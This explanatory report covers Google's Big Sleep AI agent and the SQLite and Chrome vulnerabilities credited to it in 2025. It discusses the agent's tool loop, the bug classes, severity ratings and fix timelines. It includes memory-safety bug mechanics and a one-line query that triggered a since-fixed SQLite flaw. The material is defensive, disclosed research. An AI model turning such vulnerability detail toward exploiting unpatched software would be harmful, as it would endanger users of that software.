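# Chrome security fixes credited to Google's Big Sleep AI agent in 2025

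## What is Big Sleep, and what had it found before Chrome?

Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's in-house team of vulnerability researchers, to find unknown security flaws in software. From August 2025, Google's release notes for Chrome's stable channel, the version most people run, marked certain fixes "Reported by Google Big Sleep" where a researcher's name would usually go. Most of those fixes were in V8, Chrome's engine for running JavaScript and WebAssembly, and the rest were in ANGLE, which translates web graphics commands for the computer's graphics system. By August 2025, Google had already publicised two of the agent's finds, both in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine.

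A vulnerability is a software bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Both SQLite finds were memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not access. An attacker who can control such a write may be able to make the program run their own code. A CVE is the public identifier for one known vulnerability, such as CVE-2025-9478 for one of the Chrome bugs, and does little more than identify the bug. SQLite's developers complain on their website that bug hunters gain prestige, and sometimes money, from the number and severity of the CVEs they write, and that many CVEs exaggerate their impact as a result.

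The standard automated way to look for such bugs is fuzzing, which means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Common fuzzers such as AFL use code coverage as a guide. When a mutated input makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it further. This method is less effective at finding bugs that depend on a particular combination of values in code the fuzzer has already reached.

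### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Big Sleep began as Project Naptime, which Project Zero started in mid-2023 and named for the naps its researchers hoped to take while it did their jobs. Two of those researchers, Glazunov and Brand (2024), described the project in June 2024. In that description, they were responding to Meta's conclusion that no language model did very well on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of finding and triggering bugs in small programs. Glazunov and Brand thought the tests were unrealistically hard. Unlike a human researcher, the model was given a whole source file and had to produce a crashing input at once, in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning, and it could not try an input and see what happened.

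Naptime runs the model in a loop with tools. The model first reads code through a code browser, which shows any function or variable the model requests, along with every place that refers to it. The model then forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong and writes an input that should trigger the fault, using a Python tool for exact arithmetic or complicated inputs. A debugger runs the target program on that input and can pause at chosen lines to show the values there. If the program behaves normally, the model uses the output to revise the input or drop the hypothesis. If the program crashes, the model files a report, and a separate controller program checks that the crash occurs. The model can also give up.

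That last check matters because a language model can easily write a convincing account of a bug that does not exist, but a crash is much harder to fake. Glazunov and Brand likewise attribute much of fuzzing's popularity to the fact that a fuzzer, unlike tools that only read the code, produces an input anybody can rerun. To make the crashes more dependable, they compiled the target with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it accesses memory incorrectly instead of letting it continue with corrupted data. The people who review the agent's reports still have to judge whether a given crash is of any use to an attacker.

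The researchers had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses within a single run, but they found this highly inefficient in practice. They instead started many independent runs, each able to pursue its own hypothesis, and used the automatic check to identify the successful ones.

The benchmark scores rose a good deal, but the headline figure compares different numbers of attempts. Glazunov and Brand reported an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tests with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The 0.05 was Meta's figure for one attempt, and the 1.00 was the best of ten or twenty. With twenty attempts, Meta's original prompt reached 0.20, so the like-for-like gain was fivefold. On a single attempt the gain was larger, from 0.02 to 0.71. The harder memory-corruption tests contained a shortcut, a check on input characters that a model could trip without finding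 the intended bug. With the shortcut removed and AddressSanitizer used throughout, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.22 on one Naptime run, compared with 0.27 with the plain prompt. Over twenty runs it scored 0.58, compared with 0.32. The benefit for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which later found the first SQLite bug, therefore came from combining the loop with repeated attempts.

Glazunov and Brand wrote that substantial progress was still needed before such tools would matter to the daily work of security researchers. Every benchmark program contains a bug, and the route to it is always the same, whereas a large part of the job in real software is knowing where to look.

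### Why variant analysis

The team decided where to look by using variant analysis, which means starting from a bug that has already been fixed and searching for similar ones nearby. They had leaned towards this approach from the start of the project, then called Naptime. By November 2024, the project had become a collaboration with Google DeepMind under the name Big Sleep. That month, Google Project Zero announced the agent's first real-world find and gave two reasons for choosing variant analysis.

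One reason was that attackers kept exploiting variants of vulnerabilities that vendors had already patched, which suggested that fuzzing was missing those variants and that looking for them by hand was worthwhile. The other was that telling a model there was a bug in a particular place, and that there is probably another like it, gives it a specific theory to test, while asking it to find a vulnerability somewhere in a large program leaves the task almost entirely open-ended. This approach also means that people do part of the searching before the agent starts, by choosing the program and the changes to look at.

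The team chose SQLite for its first extensive trial on real software. Earlier in 2024, Team Atlanta had found a bug in SQLite during the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and Project Zero wanted to see whether its agent could find something more serious. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They gave the agent a change's description and text, and asked it to review the current code for related problems that the change might have left unfixed.

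### The SQLite bug of October 2024

The bug concerns virtual tables, which a query can read like ordinary tables although program code produces their contents on demand. One of them, generate_series, returns a run of numbers. Before SQLite runs a query on it, the function seriesBestIndex goes through the query's conditions and works out how to apply them. Each condition has a field, iColumn, that holds the number of the column it concerns. Columns are numbered from 0, and −1 means that the condition concerns the row identifier instead of a numbered column.

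The function did not handle the marker correctly. It subtracted 1 from each column number so that start, stop and step, numbered 1 to 3, became 0 to 2. For the row identifier, numbered −1, this gave −2. The function then used the result as a position in an array of seven slots and wrote a number there. An array has no slot −2, so the number was written to memory just below the array. In the team's tests, that memory held a pointer (a stored memory address) that the function followed on its next pass through the loop, and the write replaced the pointer's lower 32 bits. Google Project Zero judged this likely to be exploitable, but noted that the exact effect depends on the compiler and its settings.

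The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, started from a change to how SQLite handles conditions shared between the branches of an OR in virtual-table queries. It suspected two functions that the change had touched, and adapted a test that came with the change. The test failed to run because it relied on an extension missing from the team's build. The agent learned this from the error message, searched the source for available virtual tables, and chose generate_series. Its test queries then crashed the program in seriesBestIndex, which was not one of the functions it had suspected.

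Up to that point the agent's hypothesis had been little more than "incorrect constraint handling", and the team called it quite vague. After the crash the agent did much better. It traced the failure to the value −1 and wrote a one-line query that triggers it every time:

`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The crash was less serious than the bug behind it because the team had built SQLite with debug assertions, which are checks that stop a program when one of its programmers' assumptions turns out to be false. One assertion, a few lines above the bad write, required the index to be between 0 and 2. The agent reported that this check had failed and explained the cause. The human researchers established why the bug was dangerous through their own testing of what happens in a release build, where the check is absent and the write goes ahead.

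The team reported the bug in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The bug had not appeared in an official release, so no users had been at risk. The team saw this as the appeal of the method, since attackers cannot use a flaw that is fixed before the software ships.

Google Project Zero believed that no AI agent had a earlier "public" success of this kind, meaning the discovery of a new and "exploitable" memory-safety bug in software that many people use. The word "public" allows for earlier finds that nobody had disclosed. "Exploitable" distinguishes the bug from the one Team Atlanta had found earlier in the same program, a null-pointer dereference, which typically only crashes the software.

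### Why fuzzers had missed it

A one-line query could trigger the bug, but no fuzzer had found it even though SQLite is heavily fuzzed. This was mostly because the existing fuzzers were not testing the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, tested SQLite without the generate_series extension. A second fuzzing setup used an older copy of seriesBestIndex that did not have the bug. A third could have tested the same program the agent worked on, but apparently few people used it.

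The team then ran the fuzzer AFL on the same target, following SQLite's own instructions and making sure that the starting examples contained the words generate_series and rowid. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. The team tried making the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to the dictionary from which AFL builds its inputs, and concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing query. Code coverage was a poor guide. This makes sense because a harmless condition on an ordinary column runs much the same lines of code as the condition on the row identifier that triggers the bug, so coverage gives little indication of whether the fuzzer is getting closer to the bug.

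The experiment shows that the agent could reach a bug that a standard fuzzer, used in the standard way, did not find in 150 hours. It does not show that the agent is better than fuzzing in general. The 150 hours amount to a little over six days on one processor core, which is a small fuzzing campaign, and the team gave no matching figure for the agent's computing time or its unsuccessful runs. As Google Project Zero conceded, AFL is also not the best fuzzer for a language like SQL, because most mutated queries are malformed and SQLite rejects them before they reach any interesting code. The team called its results highly experimental and said that a fuzzer written for the specific target would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities.

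### CVE-2025-6965

Google's next announcement about SQLite came on 15 July 2025. In *A summer of security*, its president of global affairs, Walker (2025), wrote that Big Sleep had discovered a critical flaw, CVE-2025-6965, that was "known only to threat actors" and at risk of exploitation. He said Google had predicted that somebody was about to use the flaw and had prevented it. He believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil a real-world attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

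That week, a Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the company's threat intelligence analysts had found traces of attackers preparing to use an unknown vulnerability, but could not immediately tell which one. They passed the limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. Sandra Joyce, who led Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that without the agent, a person would have had to go through two different versions of the source code to find the vulnerability. If the agent did the same, its task resembled the 2024 experiment, with people supplying the starting point and the agent searching around it.

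The bug is real, and outsiders could examine it. Google released a technical advisory in late August, which Coopersmith (2025) quoted in *SQLite* on a public security mailing list. According to the advisory, SQLite keeps an index of the columns in an aggregate query, the sort that computes totals or counts. When a query refers to more than 32,767 distinct columns, SQLite cuts the index from a 32-bit number to a signed 16-bit one. A signed 16-bit number cannot exceed 32,767, so the value wraps round and becomes negative, and SQLite then reads and writes outside an array. As in 2024, the cause is a negative number where the code expects a position in a list.

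On other points, the public documents, including some of Google's own, fit Walker's account less well. Google supplied the main entry in the official CVE database, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), which rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10, "High" rather than critical. The entry credits the find to Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep", whereas Walker said the agent made the discovery. SQLite's developers describe the consequence as a read off the end of an array and say an attacker must first be able to inject their own SQL statements, which few applications allow. The dates also differ, though this looks like careless record-keeping and matters little. SQLite's developers say they fixed the bug on 27 June 2025 and released the fix the next day, while Google's advisory gives 28 June as the date Google reported it and 30 June as the date of the fix.

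Nobody outside Google could check the part of the story that made it remarkable. Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what its analysts had seen, and it refused SecurityWeek's request for technical details. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* noted that it was unclear what information the agent had received and how Google knew that an attack was coming. SecurityWeek could find no reports of anyone ever exploiting a SQLite flaw in the wild. The list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, included no SQLite flaws, although that list is known to be incomplete.

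How much credit the agent deserves depends largely on those clues. If the analysts knew only that the target was SQLite, finding the right flaw within days was a considerable feat. But if they had a fragment of the attackers' code, or knew which part of SQLite it used, most of the work of finding the flaw was done before the agent started. Google's phrase "limited indicators" fits either case.

Some indirect evidence appeared a year later from Android, which includes its own copy of SQLite. In June 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026) relayed a warning from Android that attackers might be making limited, targeted use of a flaw, CVE-2025-48595, and CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. OSV's database entry *ASB-A-430889718* (2026) places the fix in Android's copy of SQLite. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, traced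 the fix to SQLite 3.44.5, released in July 2025, in a statement that Final (2026) posted online. One observer found that the relevant change was the patch for CVE-2025-6965 and guessed that the two were the same bug or close variants, in a comment logged in CIRCL's vulnerability database (2026).

The guess may well be wrong, because Android's patch covers several bugs. The commit message *Copy 24Q3 sqlite 3.44.5 into 3.44.3 directories* shows that Android's engineers brought in the whole of the newer SQLite version at once. The patch changes the function at fault in CVE-2025-6965, but it also changes concatFuncCore, and SQLite's developers list a separate integer overflow in the concat_ws function, CVE-2025-3277, which they had fixed in February 2025. Android's description, an integer overflow "in multiple locations", would fit either bug or both. If the guess is right, it supports Google's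 claim that attackers had the flaw. It also makes "cut off" look too strong, because Android phones without the update would have stayed open to attack long after SQLite's developers published their fix. In April 2026, CISA assessed that a proof of concept existed for CVE-2025-6965, which is a step short of known attacks, and that assessment was still in MITRE's database in November.

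## Which Chrome bugs were credited to Big Sleep in 2025?

In its 2025 release notes for Chrome's stable desktop channel, Google credited Big Sleep with reporting thirteen vulnerabilities, ten in V8 and three in ANGLE. The first fix came out on 12 August, four weeks after Walker's announcement about SQLite, and the last on 17 November. The severity ratings in the table are the Chrome team's, and the last column shows the number of days from Big Sleep's report to the release that fixed the bug.

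| CVE | Component | Bug type | Chromium severity | Reported | Released | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-8901 | ANGLE | Out-of-bounds write | High | 30 July | 12 August | 13 |
| CVE-2025-9132 | V8 | Out-of-bounds write | High | 4 August | 19 August | 15 |
| CVE-2025-9478 | ANGLE | Use after free | Critical | 11 August | 26 August | 15 |
| CVE-2025-10502 | ANGLE | Heap buffer overflow | High | 12 August | 17 September | 36 |
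| CVE-2025-10891 | V8 | Integer overflow | High | 9 September | 23 September | 14 |
| CVE-2025-10892 | V8 | Integer overflow | High | 10 September | 23 September | 13 |
| CVE-2025-11215 | V8 | Off-by-one error | Medium | 19 August | 30 September | 42 |
| CVE-2025-11219 | V8 | Use after free | Low | 19 August | 30 September | 42 |
| CVE-2025-12036 | V8 | Inappropriate implementation | High | 15 October | 28 October | 13 |
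| CVE-2025-12432 | V8 | Race | High | 18 August | 28 October | 71 |
| CVE-2025-12433 | V8 | Inappropriate implementation | High | 7 October | 28 October | 21 |
| CVE-2025-12441 | V8 | Out-of-bounds read | Medium | 10 September | 28 October | 48 |
| CVE-2025-13224 | V8 | Type confusion | High | 9 October | 17 November | 39 |

The reports are closer together in time than the releases. All thirteen date from the eleven weeks between 30 July and 15 October, and six of them from 4 to 19 August.

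Google credited Big Sleep with thirteen bugs, but the agent may have found more, because Google does not list every fix. Chrome 141, for example, had 21 security fixes. Google listed twelve and covered others with a line about "internal audits, fuzzing and other initiatives", which could easily include bugs found by its own tools. Google also leaves out bugs that researchers catch before they reach the stable channel, and thanks those researchers collectively. The listed bugs were therefore already in the version of Chrome that most people use, unlike the SQLite bug of October 2024, which had never been in an official release.

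The start and end dates are less certain than the rows. *Google Chrome Stable Channel Updates*, a forum thread that reproduces the notes from June to early October, has no Big Sleep credit before 12 August, but its lists for several of the summer updates are incomplete. For December, Mondoo's *CHROME-2025-12-02* (2025), a security company's copy of the notes for Chrome 143, lists three bugs "Reported by Chrome" and none from Big Sleep, and Google named other reporters for the bugs in its two smaller security updates that month. The agent may still have been finding bugs without being named, since by September 2026 the credits in Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) included the plain "Reported by Google".

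### V8 and ANGLE

Both components process content from untrusted sources. Most web pages contain JavaScript programs, which Chrome runs as soon as the page loads, without asking the user. V8 first translates a script into bytecode, a compact list of simple instructions, and runs it with an interpreter called Ignition. Depending on how much optimisation the code needs, V8 then uses further compilers to produce faster machine code. V8 also runs WebAssembly, a low-level format for programs written in languages such as C++.

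Web pages reach ANGLE through WebGL, the interface that lets scripts draw 3D graphics. WebGL follows OpenGL ES, a graphics standard that many computers do not support directly, so ANGLE translates WebGL commands for whatever system the computer has, such as Direct3D on Windows. The page's author chooses the commands and their data, so anyone who can get a user to visit a page can trigger a mistake in how ANGLE handles an odd combination.

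In 2025, Google reported exploits in the wild for V8 bugs fixed in June, September and November, and for ANGLE bugs fixed in July and December. None of these bugs was among the thirteen credited to Big Sleep. Vlad Stolyarov, one of the two people credited for the July ANGLE bug, is also credited for the SQLite flaw CVE-2025-6965.

V8 and ANGLE normally run in different processes, which matters for the severity ratings. V8 runs a page's scripts in a renderer process, inside a sandbox that restricts access to the user's files and most of the operating system. An attacker who takes over V8 is usually still inside that sandbox and needs a second bug to get out. ANGLE mostly runs in a separate graphics process, where restrictions are generally looser because the process needs access to the graphics drivers.

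### What the bug types mean

Both SQLite bugs led to out-of-bounds memory access. A write outside the intended block of memory can corrupt adjacent data, and a read can reveal that data, which may help an attacker find where things are in memory. The heap buffer overflow in ANGLE is also an out-of-bounds access. It goes past the end of a block in the heap, the pool of memory a program draws from as it runs.

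An off-by-one error is a boundary that is wrong by one. For example, the slots in a seven-slot array are numbered 0 to 6, so code that counts up to and including 7 will try to access a slot that doesn't exist.

A use-after-free bug occurs when a program frees a block of memory but later uses an old pointer to it. By then the block may hold other data, which the program treats as the original. An attacker who can choose the new data may gain control of what the program does next.

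Integer overflow happens when a number is too large for the space set aside for it. The computer keeps only the part that fits, so the program continues with a wrong value. This does no harm until the program uses the number as a size or a position.

In a race, two parts of a program run at the same time and share data, and the result depends on which one reaches the data first. For example, one part might check the length of an array just before the other shortens it, so the first part then has the wrong length.

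Type confusion is a bug in which a program treats one kind of data as another. JavaScript engines are prone to it because a JavaScript variable can hold a number now and an object later. V8 gets much of its speed by predicting from earlier runs what type of data a variable will hold and compiling machine code for that type. If the compiler leaves out a necessary check that the variable still holds that type, the code may use an ordinary number as a memory address.

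"Inappropriate implementation" means only that the code does something it should not. In the notes for Chrome 142, Google (2025) also used this label for bugs in Autofill and in Chrome's extensions system, so the label does not show that CVE-2025-12036 and CVE-2025-12433 were memory-safety bugs.

The number of bugs of each type means little, because some labels name the programmer's error, others name the damage, and a single bug can have both. The SQLite flaw CVE-2025-6965 involved both truncating a number to fit a smaller space and accessing memory outside an array, but Chrome's notes would have given it only one of those labels.

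### A V8 bug in detail: CVE-2025-10891

In *Patch gap to mobile renderer RCE*, Mišetić, Hill-Daniel and Liu trace one of the two integer overflows to how V8 handles errors in JavaScript programs.

A JavaScript programmer can put code that might fail in a "try" block and follow it with a "catch" block, which runs if there is an error. When V8 translates a function into bytecode, it makes a table of these blocks. Each entry records where the "try" block starts, where it ends, and where to jump if an error occurs in between.

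V8 stored that last position in a 28-bit field, which can hold numbers up to 268,435,455. If a function's bytecode was so long that the "catch" block came after that point, V8 kept only the lowest 28 bits of the position without reporting a problem. If an error then occurred inside the "try" block, the interpreter jumped to an unrelated part of the function, possibly into the middle of an instruction, and could not detect the mistake.

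This mistake is similar to the one behind CVE-2025-6965, where SQLite stored a 32-bit number in 16 bits. In both cases the code works for programs of normal size, so a reviewer has to consider sizes that nobody would reach by accident. An attacker can create a page with hundreds of megabytes of bytecode in one function, even though no ordinary website has one that large. Fuzzers are probably bad at finding bugs like this because they keep each input small to run more tests.

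Less is public about CVE-2025-9132, the first V8 bug in the table. *PT-2025-33889* (2025), a database entry from the security company Positive Technologies, links it to how V8 parses "await using" in C-style loops. Parsing is the step in which V8 works out a script's structure from its text. A C-style loop sets a starting value, a condition for continuing and a step. "Await using" declares a resource, such as an open file, for the program to clean up automatically. It is a recent addition to JavaScript, so there had been less time to find mistakes in V8's handling of it. The entry does not explain how a parsing mistake led to a write outside the bounds of an array.

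The public descriptions of the ANGLE bugs don't explain what caused them. When Google fixed CVE-2025-9478, heise online's *Google Chrome* noted that the company had disclosed little about it. The article's only details were that the bug was a use after free in the code that draws WebGL graphics and that a specially crafted web page could trigger it.

### Severity, and the one Critical bug

Of the thirteen bugs, one was rated Critical, nine High, two Medium and one Low. The Chrome team rates bugs mainly by what an attacker could do with them and what the attacker would need first. A bug that lets a page run the attacker's code inside the sandbox is usually rated High. Critical is for bugs that could, on their own, let a page escape the sandbox and act with the user's privileges. If the attacker must first take over the renderer process to escape the sandbox, the bug is normally rated High.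 Mondoo's *CVE-2026-16413* describes a later ANGLE bug of this kind, which was rated High.

Bugs of the same type can get different severity ratings. Among the bugs credited to Big Sleep, Chrome's team rated a use-after-free bug in ANGLE Critical and one in V8 Low.

The forum thread lists only one other bug rated Critical from June to early October 2025. It was a use-after-free that Looben Yang reported in the code for service workers, which are scripts that a website can run in the background.

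The reason CVE-2025-9478 was rated Critical is only partly clear. The entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9478* (2025), describes an attack that requires only a crafted web page, not prior control of the renderer process. That fits the definition of Critical, given that ANGLE runs in the less restricted graphics process. It cannot be the whole reason, though, because CVE-2025-8901, another ANGLE bug that Big Sleep had reported less than two weeks earlier, was rated High. Perhaps the use after free in CVE-2025-9478 gave an attacker more control than the out-of-bounds write in CVE-2025-8901, or worked on a system where the graphics process had weaker restrictions. The public entry does not give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

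INCIBE's entry also gives the bug a score of 8.8 out of 10, or "High", on CVSS, a scoring system used across the software industry. This is probably not much of a disagreement with Chrome's team. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9132* (2025) gives the V8 bug the same score, assuming that the damage stays within the component under attack. Assuming instead that the damage spreads beyond it, as in a sandbox escape, raises the score to 9.6 if everything else stays the same. So whoever scored CVE-2025-9478 seems to have treated it as an ordinary browser bug. The Chrome team's rating is the better guide to how dangerous the bug was, because the team had the full report and the code.

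### From report to release

The thirteen fixes reached the stable channel a median of 21 days after the bugs were reported. The fastest took 13 days, and the slowest, for the race condition in V8, took 71. These figures count days until the release date, but Google rolls out each release over days or weeks, so many users would have waited longer. They also exclude bugs that Google had not yet fixed, because the release notes list a bug only once it has a fix.

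Severity accounts for part of the spread. The three bugs rated Medium or Low took 42 to 48 days, and their fixes came out with a new major version of Chrome, either 141 or 142. Seven of the ten bugs rated High or Critical took 21 days or less.

The 71 days for CVE-2025-12432 are harder to explain. Races depend on timing and can be difficult to reproduce, which may have slowed the fix, but another High-severity race in V8 took only 20 days after Seunghyun Lee, an outside researcher, reported it in July. The delay was not extreme for Chrome, since the same release fixed a Medium-severity bug in the extensions system that Luan Herrera had reported in February 2021.

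There is also little sign that Google fixed Big Sleep's bugs faster than other people's. Three outside researchers, including Lee, reported High-rated V8 bugs that Google also fixed in Chrome 142. Those fixes took between 18 and 39 days, and Big Sleep's figures are in the same range. However, this comparison covers only a few bugs, and some bugs are harder to fix than others.

On 21 October, Google released version 141.0.7390.122 and listed CVE-2025-12036, a High-rated bug in V8, as fixed in it. Google later corrected the notes to say that the update contained no security fixes and that the fix for this bug would come in Chrome 142, which came out on 28 October. If the original notes had been right, the figure for this bug would have been six days instead of 13. Anybody who had installed the first update and relied on those notes was still exposed to the bug for a week.

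Google also corrected the notes for Chrome 142. On 17 November it added five type confusions in V8, all reported by Seunghyun Lee, which it had fixed in that release but left out of the list. The correction did not change Big Sleep's total. The earlier version, kept in a copy by the FreeBSD operating system project, has the same four Big Sleep credits. The corrected notes list eleven V8 bugs for Chrome 142, including four from Big Sleep and five from Lee.

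### The bug that shipped beside an exploited one

On 17 November, Google released an update with two security fixes, both for type confusions in V8. Big Sleep had reported one, CVE-2025-13224, on 9 October. Clément Lecigne of Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed and other serious attackers, had reported the other, CVE-2025-13223, on 12 November, and Google knew of an exploit for it in the wild. BeyondMachines' *Google releases emergency Chrome update to patch actively exploited vulnerability* lists both with a CVSS score of 8.8, but confirms attacks only for Lecigne's bug.

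The public information does not show that attackers were using the bug Big Sleep reported. It may be related to the bug Lecigne reported, since both are type confusion bugs in V8, but such bugs are common there and Google did not connect the two. Big Sleep's report came 34 days before Lecigne's, so the agent cannot have found its bug by looking for variants of the one in his report.

On 17 September, Google had also fixed a Big Sleep bug, the heap buffer overflow in ANGLE (CVE-2025-10502), in the same update as an exploited V8 bug that the Threat Analysis Group had reported only the day before. The two Big Sleep bugs were fixed 36 and 39 days after they were reported, longer than any of the agent's other High-rated bugs except the race condition. Google may have had both fixes ready and included them because it was already sending out urgent updates.

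## What does a "Google Big Sleep" credit prove about the AI's part?

A credit in Chrome's release notes names who reported a bug, but gives almost no information about how they found it. In the notes for Chrome 142, Google listed each bug on a single line with the same seven items. The table shows the line for the race condition in V8 that took 71 days to fix.

| Item | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
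| Reward | N/A | What Google paid the reporter |
| Bug number | 439522866 | The report's number in Chromium's issue tracker |
| Severity | High | The Chrome team's rating |
| CVE | CVE-2025-12432 | The vulnerability's public identifier |
| Type and component | Race in V8 | The kind of bug and the part of Chrome it affects |
| Reporter | Google Big Sleep | The credit |
| Date | 18 August 2025 | When the reporter filed the report |

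The credit line is good evidence that all thirteen bugs were real and not false reports from the model, since the Chrome team would be unlikely to rate and fix a bug that did not exist. But the line would look the same whether the agent had searched all of V8 by itself or an engineer had shown it one suspicious function and asked what was wrong.

The name is also slightly ambiguous, because the people who built the agent use it too. Google Project Zero credited its 2024 account of the SQLite bug to "the Big Sleep team". *Stronger with every update* (2026), an article by the Chrome Security Team, removes most of the ambiguity by describing Big Sleep as an agent that "successfully found bugs" in V8 and Chrome's graphics code in 2025.

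Google can credit a person and an AI tool together. In the July 2026 notes for Chrome 151, it credited a V8 bug to Duc Nguyen of the security firm Calif "in collaboration with OpenAI Codex Security". The CVE entry for the 2025 SQLite flaw names Vlad Stolyarov, with Big Sleep assisting. None of Big Sleep's thirteen Chrome credits names a person, which suggests that the agent played a larger part in finding those bugs than the SQLite one, though whoever wrote the notes may simply have used the project's name.

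### "External researchers" and missing rewards

Google introduced the Chrome 142 list as fixes "contributed by external researchers", although Big Sleep is Google's own agent. This was probably a standard sentence that nobody had updated. A copy of the notes on the forum MalwareTips has the same sentence above a bug "Reported by Google" on 26 January 2026. Google was still using it above its own finds in June 2026, but had dropped it by the Chrome 151 notes in July. The wording is therefore no reason to think that anyone outside Google was running the agent.

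Google listed the reward for each of the four Big Sleep bugs in Chrome 142 as "N/A". In the same release, it paid Man Yue Mo of GitHub Security Lab and Aorui Zhang $50,000 each for a V8 bug, and Seunghyun Lee $55,000 for each of five. Google has little reason to pay itself, so "N/A" does not mean that Big Sleep's bugs were worth less. Nor does it reliably indicate an internal report, because the outside researcher Khalil Zhani has the same entry for a Low-rated bug in Autofill.

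A reward would have been a useful clue to the quality of the agent's reports. Google generally pays more for a Chrome bug when the reporter demonstrates how an attacker could use it, and two bugs with the same rating can earn very different amounts. Nguyen received $1,000 for a High-rated V8 bug in 2026, although Google had changed its reward programme by then. The notes on Big Sleep's bugs don't indicate whether the agent demonstrated a serious attack or only a crash.

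The notes are also a poor basis for comparing Big Sleep with Google's fuzzers, because Google named Big Sleep but put most other internal finds under a collective entry for audits and fuzzing. The corrected Chrome 142 notes give a total of 26 security fixes and list 25 by CVE. That leaves one for what Google called "a wide range of fixes", so Google may have counted the whole group as a single fix.

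Fuzzing continued during those months. *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) describes improvements to V8's differential fuzzing, which checks whether different ways of running the same program give the same result, but does not mention Big Sleep. Any bugs the fuzzers found could have gone into the collective entry, so thirteen named credits for Big Sleep and none for a fuzzer do not mean that the agent found more. The named credits also undercount Google's internal work.

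### How much did the agent do alone?

Google described the AI's part most clearly in August 2025, when it announced 20 bugs that Big Sleep had found in open-source software, including the media tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick. The agent found and reproduced the bugs without human intervention, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* adds that a human expert reviewed the findings before the reports went out.

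"Found and reproduced" means that the agent identified a fault and triggered it, which takes much more than pointing at code that looks risky. But the phrase covers only the middle of the process. People still decided which reports to send, and outsiders see only the ones they sent. The public record would look the same whether the reviewers rejected nine findings out of ten or none.

The statement was about those 20 bugs, not Chrome. It probably describes the Chrome work fairly well, since the agent's first Chrome report dates from 30 July, only days before the announcement. However, the Chrome team had collaborated on Big Sleep, and its engineers could have helped the agent more with their own code than outside developers would have.

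Google has not explained who chose V8 and ANGLE, or whether the agent started from particular changes to the code, as it had in SQLite. The report dates are weak evidence that somebody directed the agent at ANGLE first and then V8. All three ANGLE reports came between 30 July and 12 August, and the nine reports after that were all about V8, although the agent had already reported one V8 bug on 4 August.

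The reports also came in bunches, with three on 18 and 19 August and three more on 9 and 10 September. The Chrome bugs may have come from large-scale runs, like the one that Royal Hansen, a Google vice president for security engineering, told the press had produced the 20 open-source bugs. The bunches could equally reflect when a reviewer had time to go through the bugs, since the dates are when somebody filed the reports.

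People most likely did the rest of the work in 2025. In its 2026 article, the Chrome team wrote that triage (checking a report, rating it and assigning it to an engineer) had historically relied mainly on human expertise. By July 2026, the team had automated much of triage and was using language models to draft fixes for most vulnerabilities, but it did not claim to have done either for Big Sleep's bugs in 2025.

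*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that started in April 2026. Big Sleep reviews new changes to V8 once a day and writes a test for any bug it finds. ClusterFuzz, the system that also handles crashes from Google's fuzzers, then sorts the results and files the reports. The thirteen bugs came from an earlier, less automatic setup, in which people may have had to start each run and file each report.

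### Why thirteen successes give no success rate

Google has published far less about the Chrome bugs than about the 2024 SQLite bug, for which it named the model, described the agent's steps and ran a fuzzer for comparison. For these bugs, the release notes, the quarterly summaries and the Chrome team's 2026 article do not give the Gemini version, the computing time, the number of runs or the share of findings that were wrong.

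The release notes don't show how many of the agent's reports were wrong, which matters a great deal in judging its performance. If 13 of 20 reports were correct, its success rate would be 65%, and people would have had seven false alarms to deal with. If 13 of 2,000 were correct, the rate would be 0.65%, with 1,987 false alarms.

The Chrome team said that triaging one report used to take 5 to 30 minutes, and sometimes more. At that rate, seven false alarms would take between 35 minutes and three and a half hours. The 1,987 false alarms would take 166 to 994 hours, and someone might reasonably decide that the thirteen bugs were not worth that time.

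Runs that produce no report use only computing time, because nobody has to read the result. Without the number of runs, which Google did give for Naptime's benchmark scores, outsiders cannot tell how much of the agent's success comes from its skill on a single attempt and how much from making many attempts.

Big Sleep's reports can far outnumber its useful ones. Groß counted 441 Big Sleep reports on V8 from April to September 2026, of which 95 were labelled "vulnerability". Only 45 of those 95 were "actionable", meaning that at least one fix referred to them and they were not marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. The remaining reports were not all false alarms, since some described real faults with little effect on security and a duplicate report can still be correct.

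Those proportions are not a reliable guide to 2025, because the pipeline was new, the model had probably changed, and ClusterFuzz was filing the reports instead of a human reviewer. The Chrome team writes that another bug-finding system, which it built in early 2026, had "lower false positives", presumably compared with earlier tools such as Big Sleep, but it gives no rate for either.

It is also unclear whether ordinary fuzzing would have found the same bugs. Google did not publish a test like the SQLite one with the Chrome credits. Groß later ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated a roughly 60% overlap between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli, Google's fuzzer for JavaScript engines. Some of the ten V8 bugs from 2025 may have been in that sample, but an overall estimate does not show which of them, if any, needed the agent.

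### From "Google Big Sleep" to "Google"

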